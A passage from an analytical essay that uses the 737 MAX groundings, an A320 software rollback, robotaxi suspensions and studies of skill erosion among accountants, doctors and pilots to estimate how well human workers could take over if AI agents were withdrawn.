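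Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining pilots, so Boeing designed the MAX to handle like its predecessor, partly by adding the faulty MCAS software. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new model, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Because the same crews could fly both models, the MAX was also much easier to withdraw.

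Bringing the MAX back took more work than grounding it. Pilots needed new training, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's training programme. Southwest expected to take about a month to return its 34 parked jets to service.

For about the first year of the grounding, the airlines had enough pilots but too few aircraft. A firm that withdraws AI agents is likely to be short of skilled staff instead, because it can buy desks and computers in a week, but an experienced claims assessor takes years to train.

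### How much of the flying the airlines replaced

The three US airlines with MAX jets depended on them to different degrees. The table compares each airline's MAX flights before the grounding with its later cancellations. Dobush gives the number of aircraft and most of the share figures. The cancellation figures come from HMG Aerospace, Kelleher's *Grounded 737 Max Planes Could Mean Flight Cancellations for Weeks, Airlines Say* (2019), and Michigan Public's *Airlines Cancel Boeing Max Flights Into November; Holiday Flights Could Be Next*.

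| Airline | MAX jets grounded | Daily MAX flights before the order | Share of daily flights | Daily cancellations, March 2019 | Daily cancellations, from July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 14 | 40 | 0.8% | None expected by late March | 40–45 in July, 95 in October |
| American | 24 | 85 | 1.3% | About 90 | About 115 |
| Southwest | 34 | 160 to more than 200 | 4–5% | 130–150 | About 150 |

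United at first covered nearly all its MAX flights. By July it was cancelling as many flights a day as the MAX had flown before the order, and for October it planned to cancel more than twice as many. Cancellations rose, though United had lost no more aircraft, because its later schedules included flights on new MAX jets that Boeing was due to deliver but didn't. American's cancellations probably rose from 90 to 115 for the same reason. On a simple count, American replaced none of its MAX flights.

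The share of its MAX flights that Southwest replaced depends on how many there had been each day. HMG Aerospace reported more than 200, which would mean Southwest replaced between 25 and 35 percent. The airline told The Points Guy that the MAX made about 4 percent of its daily flights, or 160. In that case, it replaced between 6 and 19 percent.

WestJet, a Canadian airline, expected to do much better. The MAX made up 7 percent of its fleet. In March, in the first week of the grounding, WestJet said it expected to cover about 75 percent of the affected flights with other aircraft and to accommodate about 86 percent of the passengers. If every flight carried the same number of people, it would have to find room elsewhere for about 44 percent of those whose flights it could not cover. It withdrew its financial forecasts for the year at the same time.

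All these comparisons are rough. Airlines moved aircraft around their networks, so passengers who had never booked a MAX could lose their flights while some MAX passengers kept theirs. Airlines also cancelled flights for other reasons. Southwest blamed winter weather and unscheduled maintenance, as well as the grounding, for the more than 10,000 flights it cancelled in the first three months of 2019. The figures still show that other aircraft did not take over most of the MAX's flying at the two airlines that flew it most.

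Airlines could cope with the grounding mainly because it affected a small share of their flights. Southwest's 150 daily cancellations were less than 4 percent of its flights and American's 115 were less than 2 percent, so most of the displaced passengers could fit on the remaining flights. Southwest's aircraft were 83.1 percent full in the last quarter of 2019. If it cancelled 150 of 4,000 equally large flights, the displaced passengers would fill about 125 aircraft, while the other flights would have enough empty seats to fill about 650. Many of those seats would be on the wrong route or the wrong day, but there would be about five times as many as the airline needed.

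American's revenue fits this explanation. The day after the order, The Points Guy estimated that American's MAX flights brought in $19.1 million a week. By early July the airline had lost $185 million in revenue, or about $12 million a week, even though it was cancelling more flights than the MAX had flown. It seems to have kept roughly a third of the MAX revenue by moving passengers to other flights, though the estimate assumed that a MAX seat earned the same as an average seat.

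If an airline's aircraft are 83 percent full, its spare seats can make up for the loss of at most about 17 percent of its capacity. That assumes every empty seat is on a flight that a displaced passenger can use. Beyond that point, the airline needs more aircraft, or some people can't travel.

### How the cost grew with time

Southwest estimated that the grounding reduced its operating income by $828 million in 2019, including $313 million in the last quarter. The reduction averaged about $2.5 million a day until the end of September and $3.4 million a day afterwards, with the same 34 aircraft parked throughout.

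The daily cost rose because the airline had planned to grow. It had expected to have 75 MAX jets by the end of 2019 and to increase its capacity by nearly 5 percent that year, but it flew 1.6 percent less than in 2018. It still had to pay for overheads it would need once the MAX returned, which raised the cost of each seat-mile. If an organisation is still expanding its use of a system, the share in the cost formula should include the work it was about to hand over. A firm that uses AI agents in one department and has already stopped hiring in three others to make way for them would lose more from their withdrawal than its current use suggests.

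Not knowing when the grounding would end made it harder to plan schedules. In March, Southwest was announcing cancellations only five days ahead. It had to rebuild its schedule for the last quarter of the year in a hurry, so it used the same timetable every week. As a result, it flew too much when few people wanted to travel and too little at the holiday peak. Southwest also closed its operation at Newark and moved its New York flights to LaGuardia, changes that outlasted the grounding.

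Boeing wrote in its annual report for 2020 that the Covid-19 pandemic had dramatically reduced air traffic and that most airlines had significantly cut their capacity. From the spring of 2020, airlines had far more aircraft than they could fill, so they no longer needed the grounded MAX jets. Only about the first 12 months of the 20-month grounding therefore tested how well airlines could manage without the MAX. Southwest had expected another 38 MAX jets in 2020, so its losses would probably have kept growing if demand had stayed normal.

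### Who paid in the end

The airlines bore the losses first. American estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 pretax income by at least $540 million, according to Fortune (2020). American and Southwest then reached confidential settlements with Boeing for that year and took nearly all of the compensation as lower prices for MAX aircraft, including some not yet delivered. American would receive its compensation over several years. Because such discounts are worth most to a customer that keeps buying the product, the settlements tied the airlines more closely to the aircraft that the FAA had just grounded.

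Boeing's annual report for 2021 shows that at the start of 2020 the company expected to owe its customers another $7.4 billion because of the grounding. It later added about $0.5 billion. By the end of 2021 it had settled $4.9 billion of this, nearly all through payments, and $2.9 billion remained. Boeing also spent about $4.5 billion in 2020 and 2021 on the abnormal costs of running its factories at very low rates. FreightWaves' *MAX grounding pushes Boeing to $1 billion fourth-quarter loss* put the company's charges at $18.6 billion by January 2020, before the pandemic.

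Boeing's settlement with the US Department of Justice was worth more than $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of those who died and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The airlines' share was part of the compensation Boeing was already paying, according to the company's announcement, carried by AviTrader, so adding it to that compensation would count it twice. Boeing's accounts confirm the overlap, because the new expense recorded for the agreement was $744 million, which covers only the penalty and the families' money.

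Boeing's shareholders thus paid for much of the withdrawal. The settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they covered all of the airlines' losses. Passengers could get a refund or another flight, but they also paid a little more to fly. Southwest's revenue per seat-mile rose 3.7 percent in 2019, and the airline attributed about one percentage point of that to the capacity shortage.

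This arrangement depended on a manufacturer that was clearly at fault and could afford to pay. It helped the airlines but did not reduce the total cost of the grounding, so an authority that looked only at the airlines' final accounts would underestimate what its order had cost.

### The 737 MAX 9 at Alaska Airlines

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded the model for about three weeks while airlines inspected their aircraft. The MAX 9 made up a far larger share of Alaska's fleet than the MAX had of any of the three US airlines' fleets in 2019. Alaska's pilots could still fly its other 737s, but it had fewer of them per grounded aircraft than those airlines had.

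The fault also affected only one model, whereas the 2019 software fault had affected both. The smaller MAX 8 doesn't have the panel that failed, so airlines could keep flying it.

Boeing recorded a charge of $443 million in the first quarter of 2024, after insurance, to compensate customers for the disruption, or about $21 million a day over three weeks. For the first grounding, the compensation Boeing paid or still owed from the start of 2020 comes to about $13 million for each day the FAA's order was in force. The comparison is loose because the 2024 charge also covers the accident, the earlier figure leaves out anything Boeing paid during 2019, and much of the first grounding fell in the pandemic. Still, a short withdrawal can be expensive when some operators depend heavily on the product and have no time to rearrange their schedules.

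### Going back to older software on the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost only a little altitude. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote that a software update to an onboard computer had introduced the weakness.

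The agency issued an emergency directive on 28 November requiring each affected aircraft to go back from version L104 to the earlier L103+ before its next flight with passengers. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, many times the number of MAX jets grounded in 2019. On 1 December Airbus announced that fewer than 100 still needed the change.

Authorities never grounded the whole type, ch-aviation (2025) reported, and on newer aircraft a technician could reinstall the old software between flights. Some older aircraft needed a different computer. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the work would take three hours of labour and cost $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for the roughly 550 US aircraft that might need it. That total excludes parts and cancelled flights, but it is far smaller than the hundreds of millions of dollars that each of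 the larger MAX operators lost.

Going back to the old software caused little disruption, even though the affected aircraft were a large part of many airlines' fleets. Airlines had covered for almost all of those aircraft within days, because the old software ran on the same aircraft, the same pilots could fly with it, and regulators had already approved it. Boeing could not go back to earlier software on the MAX, because MCAS had been on the aircraft since it entered service and the nearest earlier version that worked was a different aeroplane.

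Airlines had also not put the new software on every aircraft. The FAA's directive applied to 2,007 US aircraft, but only about a quarter of them had configurations that might need changing. The rest could keep flying while technicians worked on those aircraft. An operator that installs each update on all its systems at once loses this protection.

Reversing the software was quick, but finding the fault took four weeks, and the aircraft carried passengers during that time. If investigators had not linked the fault to one update, airlines would not have known whether going back a version would remove it. The old software was a temporary measure until July 2026, when EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) allowed airlines to install later versions that did not have the fault.

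### If the grounding had come later

Southwest was coming to depend much more on the MAX when the FAA grounded it. The airline was replacing its older 737-700s with the new model and expected to have 113 MAX jets by the end of 2020. Porter reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that the first 30 or so provided about 7 percent of Southwest's capacity. At that rate, 113 would have provided about 23 percent if the fleet had stayed the same size. That is more than the 17 percent of capacity that an airline with Southwest's passenger numbers can lose before it runs out of empty seats.

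With normal demand, the same grounding order at the end of 2020 would therefore have left some people unable to travel with Southwest, however well it rebooked them, unless it found more aircraft. Other airlines might have had little room for them, since they were also waiting for large numbers of MAX jets. Southwest could still have delayed retirements, but this works only while an airline is partway through replacing its fleet. Once it has retired its last older 737, its pilots' qualification to fly both types no longer helps, because they have no other aircraft to fly.

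Old software is much easier to keep than old aircraft. It needs no hangar, and an airline can return its whole fleet to an earlier version if the manufacturer has kept that version and it still works with everything else on board. The A320 had to go back only one version. A version from five years earlier might no longer work with the aircraft's other computers, and it would need retesting before anyone could rely on it.

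## How human drivers replaced suspended robotaxis, and how long they could

A passenger who loses a robotaxi service can usually book a car with a human driver on another app. When authorities withdrew some or all robotaxis in San Francisco, in Wuhan and on California's freeways, people were probably still driving most of the hired cars in each place. The robotaxis' small share of the work limited the disruption, as the 737 MAX's small share of fleets did for the airlines that lost it. Human drivers are also easier to add than spare aircraft, because a city can recruit many more of them in a few months without building anything. How long cities can do this depends on how many people keep driving for money, or at least keep a car and a licence.

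### Cruise in San Francisco and Baidu in Wuhan

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise had few driverless cars on the road by then. In August, after one collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to run no more than 50 by day and 150 by night.

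The San Francisco County Transportation Authority estimated in 2017 that about 5,700 ride-hailing cars were on the city's streets at the weekday peak. If the number was similar in 2023, Cruise's night fleet was less than 3 percent as large, and human drivers could have replaced it by giving one extra ride for every 38 they already gave. Ride-hailing shrank during the pandemic, so Cruise's fleet may have been somewhat larger relative to the human-driven one.

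Cruise's passengers could choose between Uber, Lyft, ordinary taxis and Waymo. Austin, Texas, provides better evidence of what people do when a ride service disappears. Uber and Lyft shut down there in May 2016 after losing a vote on background checks for drivers. In a survey of people who had used the two services there (Hampshire and colleagues, 2017), about two in five had switched to another ride-hailing company, a similar proportion drove themselves, and only about 3 percent had moved to public transport. Smaller companies had quickly signed up drivers who had lost their work. However, Austin lost only the apps and kept its drivers and cars, whereas withdrawing robotaxis also removes the cars.

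Cruise's suspension was formally temporary, but the company never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. A California State Assembly document lists Cruise as having lost its permits for deployment and for testing without a human operator, and describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. Waymo could pick up some of Cruise's passengers in 2023, but if the DMV suspended Waymo's whole service on the terms it applied to Cruise, no rival robotaxi company could step in, and all its passengers would need human drivers.

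In mid-2024, Baidu had about 400 robotaxis in Wuhan and planned to have 1,000 by the end of the year. The city also had tens of thousands of human-driven taxis and ride-hailing cars, so passengers had plenty of other cars to call when the authorities suspended the robotaxi service after the mass stall of 31 March 2026. They may have had to wait at first, because a car that stalls in traffic also holds up the human-driven cars behind it.

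The reported national freeze on new permits left most existing fleets running, so it did not require human drivers to replace robotaxis. Passengers lost only the rides that additional robotaxis would have provided, but the freeze did not address any fault in the cars already on the road.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025). The company had about 2,500 cars at the time, including 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area and 700 in Los Angeles. The freeway service has been interrupted twice since.

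The first pause came in May 2026, when Waymo stopped freeway rides after several of its cars had driven into sections closed for construction. In June it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026). Its report to federal regulators described more than a dozen such incursions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of July, freeway rides were resuming (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

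The second began with the DMV's order of 11 November, six days after the incident on Highway 101. The DMV had already imposed restrictions and required corrective action after the incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the November order added a freeway restriction to both the deployment and driverless-testing permits. The rest of each permit stayed in force.

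Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that five of the 13 areas where Waymo operated had freeway service. Rides on city streets continued in all of them. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that the company also kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

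The DMV will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, but the agency has set no date. On 23 November, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) mentioned the ban but did not say that it had ended.

The order left every car in service but probably reduced the number of rides the fleet could give. Suppose an average Waymo ride takes 30 minutes, including the drive to the pickup. If a fifth of rides used a freeway, and each of those now takes 15 minutes longer on city streets, the average rises to 33 minutes and the same cars give 9 percent fewer rides. Passengers in a hurry would switch to a human driver, who can still take the freeway.

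An order this narrow causes little disruption, so by the reasoning behind the cost formula, little evidence is needed to justify it. The DMV acted quickly, although according to Waymo there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101. The DMV cited the danger to construction workers and did not mention how little disruption the order would cause.

Waymo has also briefly suspended its entire Bay Area service because of the weather, on 18 November 2026, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported, and again from 23 November. These suspensions removed far more rides than the freeway ban. However, they were an easy test of whether human drivers could replace the robotaxis, because San Francisco officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel before the second one.

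### How many more rides human drivers would have to give

If robotaxis provide a share s of all rides, human drivers provide the remaining 1 − s. To replace every robotaxi ride, human drivers must increase their own rides by a fraction s/(1 − s), the ratio of robotaxi rides to human-driven ones. At a robotaxi share of 5 percent, they must provide about 5 percent more rides. At 50 percent they must provide twice as many, and at 80 percent five times as many.

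Waymo had about 27 percent of ride-hailing bookings in the part of San Francisco it served in April 2025, according to the data company YipitData. To replace it then, human drivers would have had to give 37 percent more rides. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reported more than a million rides a month across all its cities in the spring of 2025, and said the company was on course for a million a week by the end of 2026. Waymo has since grown a great deal, though much of that growth was in new cities. If its rides in its San Francisco zone have only doubled while human-driven rides have stayed the same, its share there is now about 43 percent, and human drivers would have to give 74 percent more rides to replace it.

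Drivers from outside the zone can help replace the robotaxis. If the zone accounts for a third of the region's rides, the robotaxis' 27 percent share within it is 9 percent of the region's rides, and drivers across the region would need to give only about 10 percent more rides. Passengers outside the zone would then wait longer, because some drivers would have moved into it.

Some of the increase needs no extra drivers. *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) found that Uber drivers in San Francisco had a passenger in the car for just over half of their working time. If that rose from 55 to 66 percent, the same drivers working the same hours would give 20 percent more rides. The table's third column shows the coverage this would provide.

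For larger shares, the city needs more driving hours, which take time to find. The last two columns leave out the 20 percent and assume instead that human drivers add rides equal to 5 percent of the city's normal total each week until they have replaced all the robotaxis. The 5 percent rate is an assumption chosen to show the pattern.

| Robotaxis' share of rides | Increase in human-driven rides needed | Coverage if human drivers give 20% more rides | Weeks to replace all the rides | Total rides lost, in weeks of normal citywide service |
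|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 100% | 1 | 0.03 |
| 27% | 37% | 54% | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 100% | 20% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 400% | 5% | 16 | 6.4 |

Human drivers who give 20 percent more rides can fully replace robotaxis only if robotaxis had provided no more than about 17 percent of all rides. The airlines had almost the same limit, because an aircraft that is 83 percent full has room for about 20 percent more passengers.

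The total number of lost rides grows with the square of the robotaxis' share of rides. Doubling the share doubles both the number of rides missing at the start and the time it takes to replace them, so the total loss is four times as large. We can therefore learn very little about how human drivers would manage a withdrawal at a 50 percent share from how they managed one at 5 percent.

### How drivers respond to higher pay

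When rides are scarce, ride-hailing apps raise fares. Higher fares lead some passengers to give up on the trip, which leaves fewer rides to replace, and give drivers a reason to work more. Economists have disagreed about whether drivers do work more when they can earn more. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found that taxi drivers worked shorter days when their hourly earnings were high, as if they went home once they had reached an earnings target for the day. Such drivers would be a poor fallback because they would stop early when passengers needed them.

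Farber (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, using records of every New York taxi trip over five years. Most drivers worked more when they could earn more. New drivers who responded weakly to higher earnings were more likely to quit, while those who stayed became more responsive with experience. Farber's result is the more convincing of the two because it is based on much more data.

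*Uber versus Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2021) tested how drivers' hours respond to pay. In the experiment, randomly chosen Uber drivers in Boston could pay a fixed fee to receive the full fare or more on each trip for a limited period. Hours rose by about 1.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in hourly earnings. At that rate, getting 37 percent more hours would take about 30 percent higher pay, and doubling the hours would take about 78 percent.

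The second figure goes well beyond what the experiment can support. A part-time driver can double a ten-hour week, but someone who already drives 50 hours can't. Uber also logs its American drivers off after 12 hours of driving. Some of the extra hours in Boston may have come from people who would otherwise have driven for Lyft, and switching between apps wouldn't relieve a citywide shortage.

New and returning drivers have to supply the rest. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied what happened when Uber raised its basic fares in American cities. Drivers' hourly earnings rose at first, but after about eight weeks they were no higher than before, mainly because too many drivers were competing for too few rides and spent more of their time without a passenger. After a robotaxi withdrawal, those surplus drivers would be useful because passengers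 would be waiting for rides.

Recovery was slower in 2021. As Americans began travelling again after the first pandemic year, Uber ran short of drivers and in April set aside $250 million for bonuses to attract them back. Long waits and high fares continued for months. Fear of infection and unusually generous unemployment benefits kept some drivers at home, and neither would normally apply after a withdrawal of robotaxis. But these drivers had been working only a year earlier, and people who had quit five years before a withdrawal because robotaxis took their passengers would probably be harder to bring back.

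### Crashes during the withdrawal

The human drivers who replace robotaxis also crash, so withdrawing robotaxis can cause injuries as well as prevent them. Waymo (2026) estimated in September that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes. They had driven about 270 million miles without a human driver by then, which works out to about three prevented crashes per million miles. On this estimate, if human drivers took over two million miles a week from Waymo for ten weeks, there would be about 62 more injury-causing crashes. An authority should withdraw the whole service on safety grounds only if it expects the defect to do more harm than those extra crashes.

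Potter cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Waymo has an interest in a low crash rate, and the estimate depends on which human drivers it compares its cars with. Even if the true reduction were half as large, withdrawing the cars would still cause some injuries.

An average over 270 million miles can also hide a dangerous fault. Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025, so most of those miles were probably driven on city streets and are weak evidence of how its cars behave in a freeway construction zone. A software update could also make the cars less safe immediately, but the average would take months to reflect it. The people at risk in this case were construction workers, who do not benefit from fewer crashes elsewhere.

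The freeway ban avoided much of this conflict. Waymo's cars kept driving on city streets, where they had the longest record, and at most, human drivers took over the trips that needed a freeway. Suspending the whole service would have removed the same hazard but also moved millions of city miles to human drivers.

Human drivers make their mistakes separately, a safety advantage that crash rates per mile don't measure. More than 100 robotaxis can stall in Wuhan on the same day, but a hundred taxi drivers rarely have the same fault at the same moment. Replacing one company's robotaxis with another's may leave a shared fault in place, whereas replacing them with human drivers almost certainly removes it.

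### What would use up the supply of drivers

Human drivers can return quickly because many people already have a licence and access to a car. More than 230 million Americans hold a driving licence, most households own a car, and in many cities a new ride-hailing driver needs little more than a background check and a suitable vehicle. It would be harder in places such as New York, which has limited new licences for ride-hailing vehicles since 2018 and would have to relax its rules before private cars could fill a large gap.

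When robotaxis are suspended, the drivers who can help most in the first days are those already working, but robotaxis displace these drivers first. As robotaxis take a larger share of trips, some drivers take other jobs and sell the cars they bought for the work. Almost as many people could still drive passengers, but fewer have an account, commercial insurance and a car that meets the app's rules. The share of robotaxi trips that human drivers could cover in the first week therefore falls long before the number of drivers who could eventually be recruited does.

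If its withdrawn robotaxis have steering wheels, a company could hire people to drive them, which could make up for the missing cars. Cruise was still allowed to use its cars with drivers after its suspension, and Waymo's staff are driving on freeways now. Several drivers could share each car by working different shifts. This won't work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab or those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Regulators who approve such designs give up a cheap way of replacing them.

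The supply of people who can drive would shrink only if robotaxis became cheap enough to replace private cars as well as taxis. Fewer people would then own a car, and fewer teenagers would learn to drive. Young Americans were already learning later, well before robotaxis were common. Sivak and Schoettle (2016) found that the proportion of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 46 percent in 1983 to about 25 percent in 2014. Among people in their early twenties, it fell from 92 to 77 percent, so most could still drive after three decades of decline.

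Robotaxis could therefore take over most of a city's ride-hailing while nearly everyone there still knew how to do the job, because people drive for their own reasons every day. They get no such everyday practice at work like assessing insurance claims.

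## Whether people can still do the work

In 2015 an accounting firm in Finland switched off software that had been doing part of its accountants' work for years, and the accountants found they could no longer do that part themselves. The firm's own managers chose to remove it because they wanted fewer separate computer systems, and they didn't realise how much the accountants relied on this one. Firms rarely let outsiders study such a failure, so this case is the closest direct evidence of what could happen in an office that stops using AI agents.

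### An accounting firm without its software

The software handled the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines, whose cost a company writes off over several years. In Finland a company can write off different amounts in its accounts and its tax return, and someone has to track the difference. The software tracked it and filled in the tax forms. The accountants only had to enter the purchase prices and choose a write-off method.

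Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), having found it by chance while interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general. Their fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), drew on 25 interviews with 16 people at the firm, the software's supplier and a national association of accounting firms. The researchers initially reported that the firm had used the software for more than a decade, but later gave the period as seven years.

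The replacement system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why figures in the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the two sets of write-offs. The old software had done this automatically, and one accountant told the researchers that they hadn't known it had to be done. They therefore hadn't known to ask for it when the firm was planning the new system. The planners had left the function out because they thought it was a luxury.

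The firm believed it was doing all the work, but in the cost formula its coverage of this step was zero. A manager who asks staff how much they could do without an AI agent may get a similarly optimistic answer, because staff can't report that they would omit a step they have never heard of.

Consultants from the old supplier reconstructed the missing figures. The accountants could still view past records in the old program, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had reached its results. They studied the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops, made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no date for a full recovery.

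This recovery depended on advantages that another firm might not have. The supplier was still in business, the head of the unit knew the work well, and the program followed fixed rules that the accountants could reconstruct from its old reports. People replacing an AI agent that judges each insurance claim in context would have fewer fixed rules to reconstruct, although records of its decisions would help.

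### Why nobody noticed the loss

The software hardly ever made a mistake. The tax office had often sent back questions about the accountants' reports, but it rarely did after the firm adopted the software. When a question did come, the program had usually prepared an answer, which one accountant pasted into her reply. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom looked. One employee attended outside courses and passed on what they had learned, but an accountant recalled losing interest in these sessions because the supplier would build any new rule into the software anyway.

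Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a loop. Accounting for fixed assets is laborious. Attentive practice gradually makes it easier, but software does so immediately. Because the software works, accountants become complacent and pay less attention to what it is doing, to changes in tax law and to whether the results are right. Their skills then decline, which makes the task harder to do by hand and the software more attractive. A similar loop involves their managers, who see good results and have no obvious reason to insist on training, so the accountants pay still less attention.

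Bainbridge had already argued that unused skills fade. The loop is one reason neither the workers nor their managers notice, since good results make the staff look competent. A more reliable AI agent gives its users fewer chances to discover what they can no longer do.

The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the failure. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody tested them before, during or after the years they used the software. The researchers based the loop on this one case. Practising accountants who reviewed it found it relevant to their work, but no one has tested it at a second firm. The missing allocations are better established because clients and the tax office found the errors.

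### Experts who lose practice

Studies of doctors and pilots come closer to measuring how much skill experts lose. The best-known concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 after it.

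That is a fall of about a fifth, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to do something they still do every week. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That problem might go away if the AI were removed permanently.

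The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become worse and the AI made up only part of the difference, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the two groups. Detection also fell furthest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

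The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination stayed the same. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and regarded the result as an early signal.

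In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was withdrawn, so there was no clear loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been a temporary effect that disappears after withdrawal.

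This is reassuring evidence for withdrawal, since it measures the situation that would follow an order to withdraw the AI. But the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 percent among the experienced doctors, and they had used the AI for months rather than years. The AI also only marked spots on the screen, while the doctors kept steering the camera, looking for polyps and deciding what to remove.

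Airline pilots have handed much more of their work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse. Each pilot was tested only once, so the study can't show how good they had been before.

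The same pattern appears in other jobs. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people lose skill at mental tasks faster than at physical ones. This puts office workers at particular risk of losing skill, because almost all their work is mental.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed radiation treatment planning in a North American hospital system for a year. The 42 participants included doctors who treat cancer with radiation, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how to aim the radiation at a tumour. An AI system proposed the treatment plans, and planning became 15 percent faster. One dosimetrist used to draw up three or four plans by hand, but once she had seen the AI's, she often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said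 they had become slower at planning without it.

During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch. They succeeded, but took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal, with no control group and no timed result from before the AI was introduced. The study's other evidence of lost skill comes entirely from the participants' own accounts. During the year, the researchers also added a display of colleagues' earlier decisions to the system to discourage overreliance. The study is good evidence that experts notice their own skills declining, which the accountants did not, but it can't show how large the decline was.

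Taken at face value, the losses measured so far are modest. The Polish doctors kept about 79 percent of their earlier detection rate. An insurer whose assessors' performance had fallen by the same proportion would still have a usable human fallback, provided it employed enough of them.

### People who never learned the work

One of the Finnish accountants had not done fixed-asset accounting before the software arrived. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues noted in 2018 that she therefore had no skill to lose. When the software was removed, she had to learn the work for the first time. At a firm that adopts AI agents, the share of staff in her position grows every year as new people join and older ones retire.

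Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects this kind of first learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete programming tasks with a code library none of them knew. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone would most need when taking over from an AI. The group with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

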